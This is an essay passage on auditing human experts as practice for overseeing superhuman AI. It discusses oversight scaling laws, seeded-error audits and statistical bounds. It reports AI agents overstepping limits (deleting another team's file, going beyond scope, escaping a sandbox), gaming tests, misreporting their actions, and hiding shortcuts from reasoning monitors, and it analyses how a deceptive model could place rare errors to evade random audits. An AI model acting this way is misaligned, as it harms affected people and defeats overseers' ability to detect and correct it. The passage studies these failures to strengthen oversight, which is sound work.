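To find out what happens with a larger gap, researchers can test the same method at several gap sizes and look for a trend. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with games between language models, in which one side played the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. As a rough measure of general ability, it used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

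The ratings work as they do in chess. If ability in a game matched general ability exactly, an overseer would win with this probability:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent has a 36 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points below has a 9 percent chance. But general ability may help one side more than the other, so Engels and colleagues estimated separate ratings for each role in each game.

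The results for debate looked promising. More capable judges were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, more capable judges were barely more accurate. In a different game, where one model hid malicious code in a program and another looked for it, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The stronger attackers were more likely to write malicious code that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

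Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions in the debate experiments were equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. To find out, experimenters would have to make the questions harder as the judges improved.

Engels and colleagues used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the overseer. The estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a liar, and 10 percent for finding malicious code. With a gap this large, debate gave the judge almost no advantage over guessing, since a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. Random play would almost never win the other games, so the three rates are not directly comparable.

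These estimates already allow for splitting the gap into smaller steps, where a weak overseer checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. This resembles a researcher auditing a cardiologist who judges a model. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help. The table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points, for a task that favors neither side and for one where the overseer would beat an equally capable opponent 10 times out of 11.

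| Number of steps | Success if neither side has an advantage | Success if the task favors the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 50% |
| Two | 6% | 58% |
| Three | 3% | 56% |

Intermediate overseers help only if checking work is much easier than misleading the checker. A developer who put a family doctor between the researcher and the cardiologist would need some reason to think this holds in cardiology. Otherwise, the family doctor would only add another way for the audit to fail.

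Language models played every role in these games, so the results are weak evidence about people. But a researcher could use the same design to audit medical students, general cardiologists and subspecialists on cases with known answers, and measure how quickly the audit gets worse as expertise increases. A steep decline would be a bad sign for overseeing superhuman models, while a slow one would be more encouraging, although the trend could still change beyond the best human experts.

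### Experts who can only rule answers out

Whether experts stop supplying useful labels also depends on what a developer asks them for. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, specialists only have to rule out wrong answers. Even if a model diagnoses illnesses better than any one doctor, a cardiologist can still confidently rule out a heart condition.

For each multiple-choice question, the developer picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that area whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the developer knows only that one option is wrong, but this is enough to estimate the model's accuracy:

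estimated accuracy = 1 − (number of options − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option

Suppose each question has four options, and on 10 percent of questions the model chooses the option that a specialist ruled out. When the model is wrong, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong options, so specialists catch only a third of its mistakes. The model must therefore be wrong on about 30 percent of questions, which gives an estimated accuracy of 70 percent (1 − 3 × 0.10).

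This approach requires more labels. At 70 percent accuracy with four options, a developer would need almost four ruled-out options to learn as much as from one ordinary label. That number rises quickly when there are more options or the model is less accurate. In one of the paper's tests, the model sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries and was right about 20 percent of the time. Matching one ordinary label in that test would take about 71 ruled-out options.

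The paper also used its estimates to guide software that automatically designs ways for language models to work together. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three tests, so experts who can only rule answers out might help improve a model as well as evaluate it. But no specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from questions with known answers.

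The formula assumes that the developer chooses the options at random, that the right answer is among them, and that specialists don't make mistakes about their own areas. It works for diagnoses that fit into a list, but not for an open-ended treatment plan unless someone can turn the plan into a set of choices. It also estimates only how often the model is right overall, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust the model about a particular patient, unless a specialist happens to have ruled out the model's answer.

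The assumption that specialists don't make mistakes matters more as the model improves. Suppose they wrongly rule out 4 percent of the correct options they see, but never accept a wrong one. With four options per question, about 1 in 76 of the questions where they rule out an option would have the wrong label. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, these errors would lower its estimated accuracy only to about 68 percent. If it is right 99 percent of the time, they would lower the estimate to 95 percent, and about four in five of the model's apparent mistakes would actually be the specialists' mistakes.

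Shared errors have the opposite effect. If a cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease and the model makes the same mistake, the formula gives the model credit for avoiding that diagnosis. So the researcher would still need to audit the specialists, ideally with some cases where a later test established the diagnosis. This approach could keep human experts useful after a model surpasses each of them on the whole task, as long as they remain more reliable than the model within their own specialties.

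## Cooperative experts and possibly adversarial models

A cardiologist who misreads a chart doesn't choose which chart to misread, so mistakes on a hidden sample of cases are a reasonable guide to mistakes on the rest. This may not be true of a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Such a model could make its errors where it expected nobody to look and do excellent work elsewhere. If so, researchers who audit paid experts are practicing on carelessness and honest error, and may learn little about catching a system that chooses its errors to pass the audit.

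Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a labeler has a 10 percent chance of being careless, and that careful labelers pass an audit 99 percent of the time while careless ones pass 20 percent of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the labeler is careless to about 2 percent. Suppose a model also has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, and that honest models pass 99 percent of the time while deceptive ones pass 90 percent of the time because they can usually tell what the audit covers. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is deceptive only to about 9 percent.

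Researchers can make an audit harder to predict by choosing the cases at random, but a deceptive model might need very few errors. If a researcher checks each label with probability q, and k labels are wrong, the chance of checking at least one wrong label is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If the researcher has a 5 percent chance of checking each label, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of 50 wrong labels, but only a 5 percent chance of finding the error if just one label is wrong. One bad label in a thousand hardly matters in a set of cardiology rankings, but one deliberate flaw in security software might matter.

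### Four kinds of failure

Failures range from honest mistakes to strategic deception. An honest mistake is a wrong answer from someone who believes it. Shirking is doing less work than the task needs and accepting the resulting errors. Playing to the grader is doing whatever earns the reward, whether or not it improves the answer. Strategic deception is knowingly giving a bad answer, or hiding an ability, to bring about something the overseer would object to.

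| Kind of failure | Expert labelers | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Common, even among specialists | Common |
| Shirking | A known problem where checks are weak | Hard to tell from playing to the grader, because a model gains nothing by resting |
| Playing to the grader | Likely where bonuses depend on matching colleagues | Frequent in some models and rare in others |
| Strategic deception | Some people lie about credentials and effort, but there is little sign of experts choosing which answers to get wrong | Isolated cases, mostly clumsy |

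Hidden questions with known answers can catch honest mistakes, shirking and answers meant to please the grader, as long as the labeler can't pick them out and the known answers are right. They are much less useful against strategic deception, because a patient deceiver would also have a good record on them.

A cardiologist's bad ranking usually looks the same whether it came from ignorance, haste or a bribe. Researchers can learn more about the cause by changing the conditions under which the labeler works. Better pay and more time should reduce shirking but do little about honest mistakes. If the errors appear in different cases after the researcher changes which cases to check, the labeler is probably responding to the checks.

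### Whether paid experts cooperate

Paid experts don't always cooperate. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the labeling company Scale AI ran a program called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI. ("Bulba" meant Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).) In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents it had obtained about the program. Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors flooded the program with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a language model.

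Work for Google often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager told Inc. that nobody verified them. The manager also described receiving 800 spammers at once from the team that assigned contributors. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some came back after Scale had caught them. Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

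Even if Inc.'s account is entirely accurate, the failure it describes differs from the one people fear from a misaligned model. The spammers wanted money for little or no work and presumably didn't care which wrong answers they gave. Anyone who knew the subject could have recognized gibberish, and the former manager complained that there weren't enough people to look for it. Many contributors also lacked the expertise that makes a real expert hard to audit.

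The case does show that ordinary audits depend on assumptions about identity. A researcher who relies on an expert's reputation assumes that the expert is who they claim to be and that someone fired for cheating can't simply return. Under those conditions a specialist has a career to protect, whereas a spammer who can come back under a new name loses very little by being caught.

Some labelers have language models do the work. *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers used a language model when paid to summarize abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and on software trained to recognize machine-written text. These workers weren't specialists, and language models are good at summarizing, so the figure can't be applied to cardiologists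 today.

More recent evidence from specialists' work does not include figures. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and that a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. When a labeler does this, the researcher is auditing a language model. This is the closest that commercial labeling comes to overseeing AI, but the researcher learns about overseeing AI only if they discover that the labeler used it. Labelers who consult the same model will also tend to make the same errors.

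Bad working conditions can lower the quality of labels even when no one commits fraud. The Japan Times (2023) reported that contractors who checked Bard's answers could earn as little as $14 an hour and worked with minimal training and frenzied deadlines. GPQA's experts earned roughly seven times as much. A project that verifies credentials and pays well can probably count on most of its experts to cooperate, although none of these cases shows how often experts cheat.

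### How often models cheat

Evaluators can measure cheating more easily in models than in people, because they can give a model the same task many times. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents (models that can take actions, such as deleting files, as well as write text) cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

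In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
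| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), whose title means "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors".)

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and three models from one company range from 8 to 63 percent. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether current models as a group are as cooperative as human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models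 didn't do so more often. AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described their actions as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding, so AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. But sometimes a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

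This kind of cheating can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI test with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's safeguards for publicly released models were off. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

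Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident, and three others in which the company's models gained access to real computer systems, partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that breaks rules to get its assigned flag is much closer to playing to the grader than to pursuing a secret plan of its own.

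Models have also shown some signs of deception. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the list can include only incidents that somebody discovered.

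### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. Google found that training can make this much less useful. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

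Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in signs of them. It would have mentioned about 89 in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. A researcher who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement even though the problem had got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the amount of language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though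 in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The model needn't have intended to hide anything. The penalty lowered the score of reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, and training favored whatever scored better. Much the same could happen in a labeler audit. If a researcher cuts a cardiologist's pay for admitting to a guess in the written reasons, the cardiologist will probably admit to fewer guesses but won't necessarily make fewer. Researchers could learn about this problem by auditing people, although the model would adapt to the penalty far more thoroughly.

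### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder kinds. It also lists limitations, including that the models may be better at covert action, or may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

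METR reviewed this argument. Its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. However, their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Barnes had earlier worked on the physics debates at OpenAI.)

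This is much of why the adversary objection is strong. If today's models are safe mainly because they would be bad at deceiving people, this reason for confidence weakens as they improve. Auditing cardiologists who don't want to deceive anyone can't replace that confidence.

The reviewers were in a similar position to a researcher working with a single expert. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments, but they still had to judge a more knowledgeable party from evidence that party had selected. They expect to work on different terms in future.

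### How people and models differ as subjects of oversight

Experts have several reasons to work honestly that a model may lack. A cardiologist has a reputation, a contract and usually another job. Cheating well also takes time, and a conscientious specialist may find it easier to do the work. A researcher can benefit from these incentives without being able to judge any of the expert's rankings. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that cheats, but that prospect may not influence the model the way the prospect of losing a medical license influences a doctor.

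People also get much less practice than models at pleasing a particular checker, so labeler audits don't test the checker nearly as hard as model training does. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 would fool a certain researcher. A labeler who gives 1,000 wrong answers has about a 10 percent chance of giving one that does, and may not notice. A training process that tries a million wrong answers will find about 100 and reward each of them, so the model will produce more like them. This can happen without any deceptive intent. In Google DeepMind's debate experiments, the same process raised a model's scores with an AI judge while its accuracy fell.

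In other ways, models are easier to oversee. A tester can give a model the same task many times without it remembering earlier attempts, which is impossible with a cardiologist. AISI saw Claude Mythos 5 overstep its task in nine of 43 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem almost four times out of five. A developer can also question copies of a model separately, as Barnes and colleagues wanted to do, whereas two cardiologists can confer.

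Running a model many times is an effective way to find rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, 300 independent runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. But the overseer still has to recognize the misbehavior, and the model might behave differently if it can tell a test from real use.

Developers can keep a complete log of an agent's actions and sometimes read its reasoning. Mercor's time-tracking software may show how long a cardiologist spent on a ranking, but not what the cardiologist was thinking. A model's written reasoning can be a useful clue to how it reached its answer, though Google's training run showed that it isn't a full account.

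Auditing people therefore gives overseers of AI no practice with some of the tools they have, and it depends on others that they will lose. A team that became very good at checking credentials, setting fair pay and keeping specialists happy would get better labels, but it would not have learned to compare copies of a model or interpret thousands of logs. This objection is more practical than the one about deception because it would still apply if every future model were honest.

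### The same wrong score, from a person or from AI

Overseers may also check a model's work differently from an expert's, even if the work is identical. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that AI had, and they made the score either too harsh or too lenient. The experts then gave their own scores, and the researchers measured how far these were from the objectively correct one.

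The 1,339 participants were all working teachers in Greece, according to the technology site Silicon Canals. In the harsh version, the student had four of five parts right, and the work was worth eight points but had been given five. The screen showed everything a teacher needed to see that the score was too low.

When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final marks were on average 22 percent further from the correct one if they thought AI had given the score than if they thought a person had. When the score was too lenient, who they thought had given it made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect in the harsh case to the teachers' belief that the AI was more able and more responsible for its score.

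This is a problem for the claim that practice with human experts prepares people to check AI. An auditor who corrects a person's unfairly low score might leave more of the error in place when the score comes from a model. The teachers could have worked out the right mark themselves, so they didn't face the expertise gap that a researcher faces with a cardiologist. A researcher who is less able to check the answer might depend even more on who seems credible. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers complains that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

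People don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information, which is a mistake when both come partly from the same evidence, because the radiologist then counts that evidence twice.

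The size and even the direction of the bias may therefore depend on the field, the kind of error and what the reviewer thinks of AI. Anyone using labeler audits as practice could measure the bias among their own auditors by telling half of them that a label came from a cardiologist and the other half that the same label came from a model. Without this comparison, they can't assume that an auditor who is suitably skeptical of cardiologists will be equally skeptical of a model.

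### Whether smaller treachery would come first

The most extreme version of the adversary objection is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can safely misbehave. An audit before the turn would find no wrongdoing because the model would not have done anything wrong yet. Cotra answers that smaller treachery would probably come first. Practice on existing models would then make researchers more likely to encounter the problem while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and there was still time to study it.

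The evidence so far partly supports this and suggests that small failures may be useful warnings of larger ones. Models cheat on tests, overstep their authority and occasionally mislead their users, and researchers have caught this behavior before any catastrophe. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behavior. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar view, that cheating when the stakes are low is a sign of trouble when they are higher.

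Most of these failures, however, aren't treachery in the relevant sense, because a model that deletes another team's file to finish a task isn't waiting for a chance to betray its overseers. Smaller treachery can give a warning only if models go through a period when they are inclined to deceive their overseers but not yet good enough at it to succeed. Such a period is probable if models improve gradually, but it might not occur if they improve suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the possibility that abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale as one of its limitations.

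Developers also have to respond correctly to the warning. If they train a model until its visible cheating stops, they may have fixed the problem or only made the cheating harder to see, as Google did by accident. The same doubt applies to a very low score on a cheating test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is good news if the test resembles ordinary work closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both. But a model that recognized tests and behaved well only during them could get the same score.

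Cotra's answer is still a good reason to expect some warning and to look for it. But it is an argument for practicing on models, because if smaller treachery comes first, it will appear in a model's logs and not in a cardiologist's rankings. When a labeler cheats, the researcher learns something about contracts, pay and supervision, but almost nothing about whether the next generation of models will be treacherous.

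### Paying experts to deceive

Researchers can give experts a motive to deceive by paying them for it, as in the experiments where people defended assigned wrong answers. A cardiologist might do most of the rankings honestly and get a bonus for each deliberately wrong one that the audit missed. This is a good reply to the complaint that human experts are too cooperative, because the researcher would practice on deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, and the cardiologist could choose the cases where an error seemed least likely to be caught.

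The cardiologist could also imitate a treacherous model that behaves well while it waits for a chance to defect. The researcher could offer the cardiologist a large bonus for slipping one wrong ranking into a thousand, at any point. An audit that only checked a random 5 percent of labels would miss it 19 times out of 20. If the actual audit caught it much more often than that, something else in the audit, such as the researcher's questions, must be helping.

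Paying the cardiologist doesn't give them superhuman abilities. This matters little for medical claims that a layperson couldn't check anyway, but it matters more for the parts of the audit that a layperson can follow. A person who invents a justification may contradict themselves after an hour of questions, while a more capable model might keep a false account consistent for much longer. It might also be better at predicting which explanation a particular researcher would believe.

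An audit that succeeds with human experts may have depended on their goodwill. Paying the experts to deceive the auditor removes that doubt, but a superhuman AI would still be more skilled than they are. If several cardiologists try hard to deceive the auditor and fail, the researcher learns that the audit can withstand deception by cardiologists. The result doesn't show how far beyond their level of skill the audit would keep working, and paying them more wouldn't show it either.

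## What an audit would need in order to count as evidence

When a researcher pays cardiologists to submit wrong rankings and try to get them past an audit, someone knows which rankings are wrong and can calculate what share the audit caught. In routine quality control, a team corrects the mistakes it finds and trains a model on the remaining labels. It doesn't know how many mistakes it missed, so it can't tell whether it caught most of them or very few.

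### How a weak check produces a good record

Laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer have the same problem. In the United States, they commonly check their screeners by re-examining slides that passed as normal. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most laboratories using this method report that they catch well over 95 percent of abnormal smears, while the figure in large blinded studies is around 80 percent. The re-examination is itself unreliable, catching only 30 percent of abnormal slides when even mild changes count as abnormal and none when only more serious changes do.

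Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal slides and the first screener catches 800. A second reader who found 30 percent of the other 200 would add 60, and the laboratory would conclude it had caught 800 out of 860, or 93 percent. If the second reader found none, the laboratory would think it had caught them all. A researcher who hires a second cardiologist to check the first can overestimate the first one's performance in the same way. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* calls a quick second look at a smear an "unverified reference test", because it depends on another person's judgment and nobody confirms the result with a tissue sample.

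Planted errors can show how much a check misses. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a test in which researchers put nine major errors into medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. More than 400 reviewers examined each of three papers, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. In a similar test, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. An editor who saw only the reviews might have taken three serious criticisms as a sign of a thorough review.

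Teams can also learn from mistakes discovered later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal for AI developers to study defects that got past review, including how much checking each one received and how long it took to find. This should work fairly well for software that crashes, but one wrong cardiology ranking among thousands may never be noticed.

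### A referee who takes no part in the audit

An informative audit needs an independent way to establish the right answer. As part of this, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, used Poland's cancer registry to find smears that had been reported as normal up to 42 months before a woman's cancer diagnosis. They mixed two other slides in with each of these, and three pathologists with 30 years of experience separately reassessed the whole set. At least two had to agree on a result.

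The registry identified the suspicious slides, but the pathologists still had to check them for abnormal cells. Some had none, so the screener had read them correctly. Likewise, a patient's death doesn't prove that a cardiologist's assessment was wrong. Checking a medical label would often require both the later outcome and a blinded review of what the cardiologist could have known at the time.

The referee also has to stay out of the audit. If a researcher can ask the referee for help with a difficult case, the result will partly measure the referee's knowledge. If the referee sees the researcher's verdict before answering, the verdict may influence the answer that is supposed to test it.

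### Keeping expert knowledge out of the method

The same reasoning applies to anything experts have written. Wentworth thought sandwiching was interesting because it kept experts, and data from experts, entirely out of the process non-experts use to train the model. He expected many readers to miss this requirement. Cotra agreed with the requirement and regretted not emphasizing it more. Once a model knows more than any expert, a method that depends on a better-informed source will stop working.

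Expert knowledge can get into an audit unintentionally. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate to help them improve as much as possible over a limited number of debates. They note that this feedback might not be available in a real oversight system. Similarly, a researcher who learns which cardiology rankings were wrong will pick up some cardiology, and a checklist based on mistakes that cardiologists found last year contains their knowledge.

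Researchers can reduce this problem by using separate sets of cases. They could develop the audit on one set, with as much feedback as they like, then stop changing the method and test it on new cases in another field, with no feedback until the end. A company that only wants good labels has no reason to work this way, so the evidence has to come from an experiment on a small part of the work, not from its ordinary audits.

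### Expert-checked material with known flaws

Some suitable material already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have confirmed most of the answers as sound or identified their flaws.

The part based on GPQA Diamond comes closest to planted errors in an expert's work. GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution to each question, and the researchers asked 20 specialists, 17 of whom had doctorates in relevant fields, to make the errors harder to spot. Ideally, a non-expert would still fall for the solution after searching the web and checking the calculations. The specialists also had to make sure other experts would agree on where the first error was. They changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

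The medical part shows how hard it can be to find a reliable way to judge which answers are correct. It began with 319 exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had answered 80 percent of them wrongly. Two clinicians tried each question without seeing the official answer, typically spending about half an hour on it. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their tests. This made the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it probably removed many of the hardest cases, where good oversight would matter most.

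Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set of questions. The clinician who worked on all of them then agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and chose the official answer more often. The other clinicians showed no significant change. An auditor who expects a lot of errors may look harder for them, so experimenters should plant errors at roughly the rate auditors would meet in ordinary work and not announce how many there are.

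*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, compares how often models and human experts could say what was wrong with flawed material.

| Flawed material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 82% | 85% (vote of three clinicians) |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
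| Arguments that misjudge whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for bad reasons | 40% | 26% |

The human figure for surgery is based on only 39 flawed sentences, and several clinicians working together might have done better on the exam answers. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Even so, relying on a referee to find the errors is already a weakness in some of these fields. Planting errors avoids this problem, because whoever planted an error knows about it even if nobody else can find it.

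An audit should count an error as found only if the researcher can say what it is, because rejecting a flawed answer is easier than identifying the flaw. A researcher who rejects a cardiologist's ranking because the prose is clumsy may be right by luck. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

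### Sixty seeded errors

Suppose physicians grade 600 answers from a medical chatbot as safe or unsafe and give their reasons. Another physician then reverses 60 correct grades and writes a convincing reason for each wrong grade. Researchers without medical training audit all 600 grades, using a method they fixed in advance, and the audit is measured by how many of these seeded errors it catches.

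The physician who planted an error knows the right grade, so if the audit misses the error, the cause is poor oversight rather than the physician's lack of medical knowledge. This matters because no audit can get the right grade from a physician who doesn't know it.

If the researchers catch all 60 errors, the audit might still miss some errors of the same kind in future. An audit that misses 5 percent of them would catch 60 in a row about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the case where a rare event never occurs in n independent trials. At 95 percent confidence, the highest plausible rate is:

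upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 errors with no misses, the bound is 4.9 percent. Missing one of the 60 raises it to about 7.7 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 errors with no misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a simpler formula for cases with no misses, which is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

The errors also have to be independent. If the physician used only six tricks, ten times each, a researcher who saw through a trick once might catch it every time. The effective sample would then be closer to six errors than 60, and the bound would be about 39 percent.

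A perfect score is worthless if the researchers reject everything, so the experiment has to count good gradings that they reject as well. Suppose they catch 40 of the 60 errors but also reject 54 of the 540 good gradings. They have made the right decision in 526 cases out of 600, or 88 percent. Accepting every grading would have been right 90 percent of the time. Catching 40 dangerous errors may well be worth 54 false alarms, but the researchers should decide in advance how to weigh them. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be real mistakes by the physicians, so the referee should review them without knowing the audit's verdict.)

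At 20 minutes per grading, this audit would take 200 hours. With 299 errors seeded at the same rate, it would take about 1,000 hours. This is a substantial cost for an experiment, but a small one for a company that spends millions of dollars on labels.

### Errors that nobody planted

Neither bound applies to kinds of error that the physician didn't plant. Suppose four-fifths of physicians' real mistakes are misread test results, like the seeded errors, and the rest come from a false doctrine that they all learned in medical school. The physician planting the errors believes the doctrine too, so wouldn't think to plant mistakes that follow from it. The audit could catch every seeded error and still miss a fifth of the real ones, whether the physician planted 60 errors or 300.

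Medical history could supply some of the missing kinds of error. Researchers could audit gradings that follow a treatment guideline that a large trial later showed was wrong. They could then check the audit against the trial's results, and the error would be one that most specialists of the time really shared. The researchers would have to work without web access, because they could easily find the trial online.

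The bounds also don't cover errors chosen to get past the audit. Suppose an audit catches everything except one unusual kind of error, which makes up 1 percent of the seeded errors. The audit's average miss rate is 1 percent, but anyone who discovers that kind of error can use it to get past the audit every time.

The person planting errors should know the checks. Researchers could ask one physician to plant 60 errors without seeing the audit's instructions. A second physician would plant another 60 after reading the instructions and seeing which of the first physician's errors got through, and would earn a bonus for each new error the audit missed. If the audit caught 58 of the first physician's errors but only 30 of the second's, it would depend heavily on keeping its checks secret, and the lower figure would be the better guide to how it might do against a deceptive model.

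Such an audit would still be only a guide. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their collection may also differ from those a deceptive model would make.

### Several expertise gaps and more than one field

Experimenters should also test the audit at three or four expertise gaps, because two may not be enough to reveal the trend. Engels and colleagues modeled skill at an oversight game as flat below some minimum level of general ability, rising above it, and flat again once a player has mastered the game. Language models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. If an audit does equally well against medical students and family doctors, both results may lie on a flat part of the curve that ends below subspecialists' level of expertise.

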